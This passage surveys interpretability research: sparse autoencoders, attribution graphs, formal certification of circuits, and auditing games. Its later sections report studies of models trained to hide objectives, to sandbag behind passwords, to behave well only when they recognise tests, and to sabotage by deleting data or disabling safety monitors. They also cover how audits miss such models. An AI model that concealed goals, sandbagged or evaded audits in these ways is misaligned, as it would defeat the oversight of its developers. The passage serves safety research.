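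Defenders reply that a probe can only find what somebody has thought to look for. For example, when Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it said it had, though a transformer cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they fixed this feature at twice its maximum, the model gave the word and said it couldn't forget it. Nobody would have thought to build a probe for internal conflict. But this is only one prompt, and a feature for honesty, an obvious thing to look for, worked just as well.

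They also tried building probes from the same few examples they had used to find features. They could not make sense of the texts that activated these probes, and steering with the probes mostly failed. But having only a handful of examples is close to the worst case for a probe, so the two results are consistent. Probes are the better choice when people know what they are looking for and have labelled data. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for exploring, when nobody yet knows what question to ask, and researchers have since tried using them this way to audit models with hidden objectives.

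The lists are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data but from different random starting weights learn different features. Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared lists from two separately trained copies of their small model, matching each feature in one list to the feature in the other whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding, because a median of 0.72 leaves many features without a close match. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the two autoencoders might have split the same material differently.

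The instability is less serious than it sounds if splitting causes it. One list might have features for "French" and "cooking", and another for "cooking in French" and "cooking in English". Both lists could accurately describe the same activations. A researcher can use a feature to explain something the model did even if the feature doesn't appear in every list.

Differences between runs matter much more for claims that a feature is absent. If a second run finds a feature for something worrying that the first run missed, the first list was incomplete, and there is no obvious number of runs after which one could stop. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then catching a second sample and counting how many are marked. The same calculation for two lists of 100,000 features with 50,000 in common gives a total of 200,000. This estimate is probably too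 low, because features that occur often are easier to find in both runs. Feature splitting also makes it unclear what to count as one feature.

### Making the network easier to read

Another approach is to train a model so that it needs less decoding. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons still had several meanings, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

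- If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three words otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives a lower loss, even though a model this small has no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activations would not be enough to give each neuron one meaning.

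Gao and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead. If most weights are zero, each neuron has few connections, and a person has a better chance of following them all. This addresses the problem of finding out what each part causes, which a list of features for one layer does not solve. However, it only helps with models trained this way, so it does not explain ordinary models already in use. The calculation above is a reason for caution here too, because a network with too few neurons can still gain by using one neuron for two purposes, however many connections that neuron has.

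### Representations a model can put into words

Some newer research focuses on the part of the activations that matters most for reasoning instead of trying to list every feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to find what a model is ready to put into words at each moment, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these representations the J-space. They took the idea from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of what the brain processes is available for report and deliberate thought.

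The J-space carries the intermediate steps when a model reasons without writing them down. The model can also use its contents for many purposes. According to Anthropic, once "France" is in Claude's J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The J-space has this influence even though its patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations.

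Some kinds of monitoring could be much easier if a model's reasoning has to pass through a small space that people can read as words. A plan to deceive somebody probably takes several steps of reasoning, and a monitor that could read those steps would not need millions of labelled features. This would also help with the objection that a network can deceive without a feature for deception, because the steps of the plan might be readable even if its overall purpose is not.

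The J-space covers even less of what a complete list would, though, because it plays no part in most of what the model does, including fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts. A harmful habit that works like grammar, such as always recommending one company's products, might never appear there. Before anyone could rely on an empty J-space as evidence of safety, researchers would have to show which kinds of harmful behaviour require it, and that they also require it on untested inputs.

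## Tracing one answer and testing whether the explanation holds nearby

To follow how a language model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know which features activate which others, from the first layer to the last. A list of one layer's features doesn't show this. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a way to trace these links for a single prompt and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model. A trace is far more detailed than a list of features, but it explains only one input. How much it helps with the huge input space depends on whether the explanation still holds when the prompt changes slightly.

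### A stand-in for the model

Each layer of a transformer contains a block of ordinary units that makes features hard to link, because the effect of a feature before the block on a feature after it depends on everything else that is active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Circuit Tracing* by using transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input, using a few features at a time. It can therefore replace the whole block, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one point in the model.

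The team used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later block, so one feature can replace what might otherwise be a chain of similar features in successive layers. Cross-layer transcoders are trained much like sparse autoencoders, but the penalty for using a feature levels off as its activation grows, which should reduce shrinkage. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

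Replacing all the blocks with the transcoder gives a new model, which the team calls the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate over ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, each layer's errors pass into the next, and a replacement model that often gives a different answer can't be used to explain the original's answer.

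Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model to each prompt. They run the original model, record how much each position attends to every other position, and hold these attention weights fixed. They do the same with the divisors that rescale the activations in the normalisation steps. They also add an error term to each block's output at each position, equal to the difference between the original block's output and the transcoder's. The adjusted model's output for that prompt then exactly matches the original's.

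This exact match is not evidence that the features are right. If every transcoder feature were zero, the error terms would contain the blocks' entire outputs and the match would still be exact. The error terms are useful because they show how much of the computation the features leave unexplained.

With attention and normalisation fixed, only multiplication and addition connect one feature to the next. The total that a feature receives is therefore a sum of separate contributions, each equal to the strength of an earlier feature times a fixed weight. The following numbers are invented, for a feature that makes the model more likely to say "Austin":

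| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | – | – | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 5 |

The "Texas" feature provides three of the "Austin" feature's five points. A feature is active only if its total exceeds a threshold. Removing "Texas" leaves a total of 2, which turns the "Austin" feature off if its threshold is 4. These thresholds are the only nonlinear part of the adjusted model.

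An attribution graph shows all these contributions as links between nodes, which are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. About a hundred features are active at each position, so the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. The team keeps only the nodes and links that most affect the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the team groups similar features by hand.

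### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

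In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer that does not go through Texas.

A graph describes the adjusted stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue the sentence with something other than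 a capital.

They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a graph of the same shape, with California in place of Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although places that are not American states needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted one specific new answer out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Some of the agreement between the graph and the feature measurements is weaker evidence. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer necessarily match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore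 give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

In a second case, the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The team had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line. They could change the final word by suppressing these features and activating one for "green", but only at the line break.

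### One graph for each prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. This is a judgement based on prompts they chose, not a measured rate. The published cases are all successes, and the researchers say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In poems, they found features for planned words about half of the time. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

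Fixing the attention weights also means that a graph shows what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph links "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters D, A and G, but "National" seems to contribute almost nothing. The team suspects that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

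Each graph describes only one prompt, which is the more serious restriction for anyone worried about the size of the input space. Changing one word can change the attention weights, the error terms and the set of active features. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by a straight line that touches it at one point. For the curve y = x², the line at x = 3 is y = 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve gives 9.61, but at x = 10 the line gives 51 and the curve gives 100. The calculation at x = 3 doesn't show how far from that point the line remains accurate.

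The team tried to read general links between features from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. These links were often harder to interpret than those in a graph. Superposition can produce a sizeable weight between two features even if they hardly ever occur together. In a graph, such links vanish because an inactive feature contributes nothing. The general weights did help explain how a model adds small numbers.

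Anthropic has released its software, so researchers outside the original team can now run such traces. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, an online platform for examining features.

### Looking for a different reading nearby

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined how stable the features themselves are. They picked one word in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and listed the 20 features most active at that word. They then tested how much the list could change when the words before the chosen one changed. The mildest change was replacing one earlier word with a synonym, and the strongest was having a language model rephrase the sentence.

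They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features in both, divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 with ten features in common have an overlap of 10/30 ≈ 0.33. The table gives the overlap for the worst layer of two models, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets:

| Features from | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 (9 of 20) | 0.05 (2 of 20) |
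| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 (16 of 20) | 0.38 (11 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 (15 of 20) | 0.33 (10 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 (13 of 20) | 0.20 (7 of 20) |

Ladner and Althoff ran GPT-2 on the reworded sentences and used the lowest and highest value of each activation to define a box. An optimisation program then searched the box for the point where the list of features found by GPT-2's autoencoder differed most from the original. The overlaps are for that point, not for the reworded sentences, so the experiment does not show that swapping one word for a synonym replaces more than half of the features.

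Most of the points in the box may correspond to no sentence, as with the boxes for the small text classifiers in the 2025 competition. With two neurons, if one wording gives the activations (1, 5) and another gives (3, 2), the box also contains (1, 2) and (3, 5), which neither wording produces. GPT-2 has 768 activations at each position, so a box drawn around a handful of real sentences can have 2^768 corners, or about 10^231. The overlap for the real sentences could be much higher than the figures in the table.

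The paper's main example has the same problem. The sentence is "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", and the rewording changes "someone" to "somebody". At the word "culture", four of Gemma's eight most active features concern biology, including one for mould growth. At the altered point, all four drop out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on them would miss the biological meaning. But the researchers found this point by telling the program to suppress those four features. They do not report which features are active when Gemma is given the reworded sentence.

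The results still count against using such features in a guarantee, which has to cover the worst case. They also fit the finding that the stand-in's error can grow quickly as inputs move away from its training data. For GPT-2, both the largest error the search found and the limit a verifier could prove grew in later layers.

Ladner and Althoff themselves report, as a counterpoint, that the model's most likely next token also changed in 21 per cent of the one-word cases. If the model really processes the new sentence differently, an accurate reading of it should change too. In the other 79 per cent the top token stayed the same, although the computation behind it may have changed. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing features and outputs on the same real sentences.

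Stability alone would also be a bad goal, because a stand-in that listed the same 20 harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. Ladner and Althoff therefore also use a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in and the part of the model it replaces, for every point in the box. They retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 to reduce this bound, which fell by about 90 per cent. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

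Whether retraining helped depended on the size of the box. When every activation could vary by 0.1, retraining lowered the typical proven limit on the error in any one activation from 320 to 95. When they could vary by only 0.01, it raised the limit from 11 to 30. The retrained autoencoder was more predictable over a wide region but less accurate close to the original input.

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays on the list by calculating lower and upper bounds on every feature's total inside the box. Suppose the list has two places, and feature A ranges from 8 to 12, B from 4 to 7, C from 3 to 6, and D from 0 to 2. No other feature can exceed 7, so A stays on the list at every point in the box. B could fall to 4 while A and C are both higher, so the verifier cannot guarantee that B stays. For the retrained autoencoders, this method guaranteed only two or three of the 20 features.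 The true number may be higher, because interval bounds are loose.

Each of these checks takes about a minute and a half on a laptop, but covers only one layer, starting from a box at that layer. Covering the whole model would require proving that each layer maps every point in its box into the next layer's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

### Checking a circuit against the whole network

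A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. The usual test is to overwrite everything outside the circuit, run the altered network on a sample of inputs, and check whether its output stays close to the original network's. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sampling with a proof that the outputs stay close for every input in a region.

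An ordinary verifier handles one network at a time, so the method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network and gives both the same input. This larger network has two sets of outputs, and the verifier has to prove that they never differ by more than a fixed tolerance for any input in the region.

They tried this on image classifiers, using the verifier α,β-CROWN. For each batch of images, they removed components one at a time and kept each removal that passed the test. For handwritten digits, the components were neurons. For the other datasets, they were filters, which detect a small pattern anywhere in an image. One version tested the circuit on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof for all inputs close to the images in the batch.

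| Images | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

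More than half of the circuits that passed on samples failed on some nearby input, and for the runway images nine in ten did. The circuits found with a verifier were proved to hold everywhere in their regions, and they needed only one to three more components on average than the sampled ones. Finding them took minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

Researchers also have to decide what values to substitute for the outputs of the removed components. They often use zero or the component's average, but a component may never output zero, and the components may never all be at their averages at once. Hadad and colleagues instead let the removed components take any values they could have for some input in the region, and require the circuit to work with all of them. The Max-of-K proofs rely on a similar precaution. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed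 Hadad and colleagues' stricter test.

These are small vision networks of the kind used in the verification competition. The regions are also small neighbourhoods of particular images, so a certified circuit explains the network near those images and may fail on others.

### Certificates for language models

Two papers apply formal methods to transformers as large as GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves what a circuit does on a list of prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step in a layer, keep their behaviour under small disturbances.

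| | Somani | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A circuit chooses the correct closing quotation mark | A head's attention stays mainly on the same token |
| Inputs covered | 1,280 listed prompts | A small box around each prompt |
| Largest model | GPT-2 scale, rebuilt for the proof | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters |
| Main limit | The proof is not about the original model | The changes are smaller than replacing a word |

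Somani began with a model of about 8,000 parameters that had to close quotation marks and brackets with the right symbol. Each task has 128 possible inputs. A solver confirmed that both circuits always make the correct choice, that each link matters for at least one input, and that neither irrelevant changes to the text nor small changes to the final activations affect the choice.

The last claim covers infinitely many states, but it is easy to check when the final step is linear. Suppose the right symbol scores 0.05 higher than the wrong one, and the weights that produce their two scores differ by 2, −1 and 0.5. If each of the three activations changes by at most 0.01, the gap between the scores can shrink by at most 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035. The right symbol therefore still scores higher after any change of that size.

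At GPT-2 scale, Somani first tried to find circuits in a trained model. For the bracket task, a circuit that was perfect on the prompts used to select it got 247 of 256 new prompts right. After another round with more prompts, a new circuit got 255 of 256. A third got 512 of 512, but only by including all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the attention steps. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 links failed on one of 512 prompts. Both tasks use the same rule, to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference comes from how the model happened to learn them.

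Somani then built a circuit that a solver could check. He had already used easier-to-verify versions of attention and the ordinary units, and had removed the normalisation steps with little loss of accuracy. He replaced attention heads with short programs that determine where to attend, and trained only the weights that carry the programs' results. The final circuit has three links and passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on the same prompts would also have shown that it chooses correctly, but the proof adds the guarantee about small changes to its activations.

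A verified circuit may not account for the whole model. Before adding the programs, Somani removed the two heads they were meant to replace. The full model still gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it already had another route to the answer. So even a correct explanation of a circuit can give a poor prediction of what happens when someone removes that circuit.

Zhang and colleagues keep the trained weights fixed. They let every number in the list that represents each token vary slightly, and calculate limits on each head's attention weights. Because these attention weights always add up to 1, limits that look too loose can still prove which token gets the most attention. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the limits allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the third has at least 0.2, which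 would bring the total to at least 1.2. The second token can therefore have at most 0.3, so the first always gets the most attention.

They applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. In 60 prompts with a repeated name, one head showed the expected pattern every time and the other did so in 36. The method certified the first head for all 60 prompts at the smallest disturbance and for 95 per cent at twice that size. It certified the second head for only one prompt at the smallest disturbance and for none at larger ones. The difference between the heads was already partly visible in the counts of 60 and 36, although Zhang and colleagues present it as invisible to anyone who looks at single inputs. Certification revealed a much larger gap.

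Neither head passed on any prompt at four times the smallest disturbance. That larger disturbance is still only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing a single word. Beyond the first layer, the usual calculation also relies on an estimate from sampled points, multiplied by a safety factor. Attacks on 450 combinations of prompt and disturbance found no false certificate. A method with fully proven but looser limits is only a fallback. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41 per cent of cases and took about 45 minutes per prompt, while attacks failed to break 91 per cent of cases.

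### The search for the smallest circuit

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. But a network with n components has 2^n subsets, and any of them could be the circuit. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, that is about 2 × 10^43 subsets. The imaginary machine from the first section would need 50 million times the age of the universe to test them all, even if testing a circuit took no longer than its other checks. Interpretability was supposed to avoid an exponential search through states, but testing every possible circuit also requires an exponential search.

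No method is likely to find the smallest circuit quickly in every case. To see why, take several units that always output 1 and put them in overlapping groups. The ReLU formula from the proof that verification is NP-complete can check whether at least one unit in a group is still on. Let the network output the number of groups that pass. If only these units can be removed, a circuit matches the network if and only if it keeps at least one unit from every group. Finding the smallest such circuit is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. This network has no varying inputs, so the difficulty comes from choosing the components. In a real network, testing each candidate circuit can also be a hard verification problem.

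"Smallest" can also mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six components. The components output y, x, x, x ⊕ y, x ⊕ y and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. Most terms cancel, so the result is always y.

| Notion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
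| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

Components 1, 2 and 3 pass the test of removing one at a time, even though 2 and 3 are useless because they cancel each other out. The last two examples also explain the same behaviour differently. Component 1 copies y, whereas components 2 and 4 combine y with x and then remove x. Both explanations predict every output correctly, so a researcher cannot choose between them by comparing their predictions with the network's output.

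Weaker notions of minimality take far fewer tests. Hadad and colleagues take the quasi-minimal notion, and a fast way to reach it, from work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) on the complexity of circuit discovery. The method starts with an empty circuit and considers adding the components one at a time, in any order. The empty circuit fails and the full network works, so at some point adding one component turns a failing circuit into a working one. Halving the range at each step finds such a point in at most eight tests for 144 components. Trying to remove each component once takes 144 tests. Repeating this until no more can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but can take on the order of 144², or about 20,000, tests.

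In an attribution graph for one prompt, the contributions to a feature add up, so a researcher can rank them and keep the largest without trying combinations. The pruned graph is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, and the ranking may change with another prompt.

If adding components never breaks a working circuit, one pass of removals gives a stronger result, a subset-minimal circuit. This is because a component that can't be removed early in the pass remains necessary later, when the circuit is smaller. In the toy network, adding a component can break a working circuit, since component 1 works alone but fails together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under their strict test if certain conditions hold. Roughly, if a circuit works whatever the removed components do, it also works when some of them return to their normal behavior.

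The same property gives a way to prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. Suppose a network fails when component a is removed, when b and c are both removed, and when b and d are both removed. Every working circuit must then contain a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of b and d. The smallest such selection is a and b, so no working circuit has fewer than two components. If a verifier confirms that a and b suffice, they form a smallest circuit. If they don't, the researchers look for larger groups whose removal makes the network fail and find the smallest selection again. Finding it is NP-hard too, but existing solvers often handle the problem well. In the experiments, groups of up to three components were enough to show that some of the circuits from the one-pass method were as small as possible.

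## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test a circuit only after they have specified the behaviour it is supposed to produce. An auditor looking for an objective that a model's developers never intended does not know which behaviour to specify, and the model may have learned to hide the objective. Nobody can test every input, so when an audit finds nothing, people need to know how likely it was to find such an objective if there was one.

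Researchers try to measure this with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a secret objective, and auditors try to find it.

### A secret that three of four teams found

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games, in which teams try to find a model's hidden objective, and ran one. Their model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

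Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability helped some of the auditing teams, though that doesn't show that they needed it. The auditing study also introduced a technique that requires no access to activations, in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

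People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an auditing agent, a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that the agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its runs. It often stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Five independent runs would have an even chance of including at least one success, so either the runs' failures were correlated or the pooling sometimes missed a correct answer that a run had found.

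According to Anthropic, interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the auditing game. In one investigation, the interpretability tools suggested that the target recommends bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have raised the success rates. Training data can also reveal the objective if it describes it, and outside auditors may not have access to that data.

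### Audits with and without access to activations

Testing tools on one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They also used two ways of training the models not to disclose it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56. Most of their results concern versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

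The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
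| Continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated red-teaming agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them too rarely or too cautiously.

No tool that uses activations performed nearly as well as the best tool that doesn't, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. But with fixed first words and a helper, it found the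 behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The autoencoder tool listed the features that were active on 50 general prompts. One of the 14 behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Features for such a behaviour may never be active on general prompts, however complete the list of features is. None of the tools that use activations helped to find this behaviour. Having the model write user messages worked much better, because some of the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent learned whom to impersonate.

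In other cases the tool produced the right clue and the agent ignored it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had then been trained to imitate answers that don't confess. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had then been trained with a method that also penalises confessions. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent,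 but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with penalties for confessing.

This may be why Anthropic found interpretability so useful in the earlier game. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed that game's idea of training on documents, so the game's model probably resembles the easier ones. The AuditBench agent also had no training data to search.

### Harmless models that look guilty

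Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor may be examining a model with no hidden objective and has to be able to say so.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with a harder game. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained harmless decoys with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team then had to tell the sandbagging models from the decoys.

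The blue team misclassified most of the models. It relied heavily on transcripts, where the decoys' habits looked suspicious. The best sandbaggers looked like weaker models because the red team had trained them to copy a weaker model's answers. Linear probes for deception did better. They correctly flagged a sandbagger across many tests, but they also wrongly flagged decoys, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them.

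Training worked better than any method of detecting sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagger showed its full ability on that test. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging. But removing sandbagging may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, and that doesn't require knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to correct this way than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

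### Audits of released models

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, looking for tendencies such as flattery, hidden goals and pretended obedience. One of its tools was an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, without looking at the model's activations. In tests on models with planted behaviours, the agent had found seven out of ten, although a person had to review the transcripts. Anthropic says the agent also found some of the behaviours described in the system card, a developer's report on a new model.

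Activations played a larger part in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the new model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests was 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic used steering to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

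Researchers usually find a steering direction by comparing a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Suppose two neurons average (5, 2) on texts that look like tests and (3, 3) on similar texts that don't. The difference, (2, −1), is the direction. Subtracting it while the model runs makes the activations on a test more like those on an ordinary request. This method requires no list of features and no circuit, and directions from sparse autoencoders did not work better.

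The intervention is strong evidence that the tests came out clean partly because the model recognised them. It is weaker evidence about the rate of misalignment. The steering removed the effect only partially, which suggests that the rate could be higher than 8 per cent. But steering can also create misbehaviour, and in AuditBench, models that researchers steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. One way to check for this is to steer the model by the same amount in unrelated directions and see how much the rate rises.

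Anthropic has cited its audits of Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lightweight version of these audits would detect a saboteur. They trained three versions of Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly.

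The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which is hard to distinguish from 2. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

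This audit also examined behaviour, not activations, and the saboteurs did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude only that their audit would probably detect a current model that was openly sabotaging Anthropic. They leave models that conceal their aims or recognise tests to future work, but the assessment of Sonnet 4.5 suggests that models recognising tests is already a practical problem.

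### How much a clean result is worth

To establish that Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests and behaves differently as a result, researchers could find a relevant direction and show that changing it changes the behaviour. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is broader, because it covers everything the model contains and every input it might receive. A failed search supports that claim only to the extent that the search would have found a hidden objective if one existed.

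Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have a hidden objective, and that a search finds 75 per cent of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 then have an objective. The search finds 75 of these and misses 25. It also finds nothing in the 900 models without one, so 925 models get a clean result. The chance that one of these has a hidden objective is

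25 / (25 + 900) ≈ 2.7 per cent

The clean result has reduced the risk to about a quarter of what it was. How far the risk falls depends on the detection rate:

| Share of objectives the search finds | Missed, out of 100 | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 75% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 25% | 75 | 7.7% |

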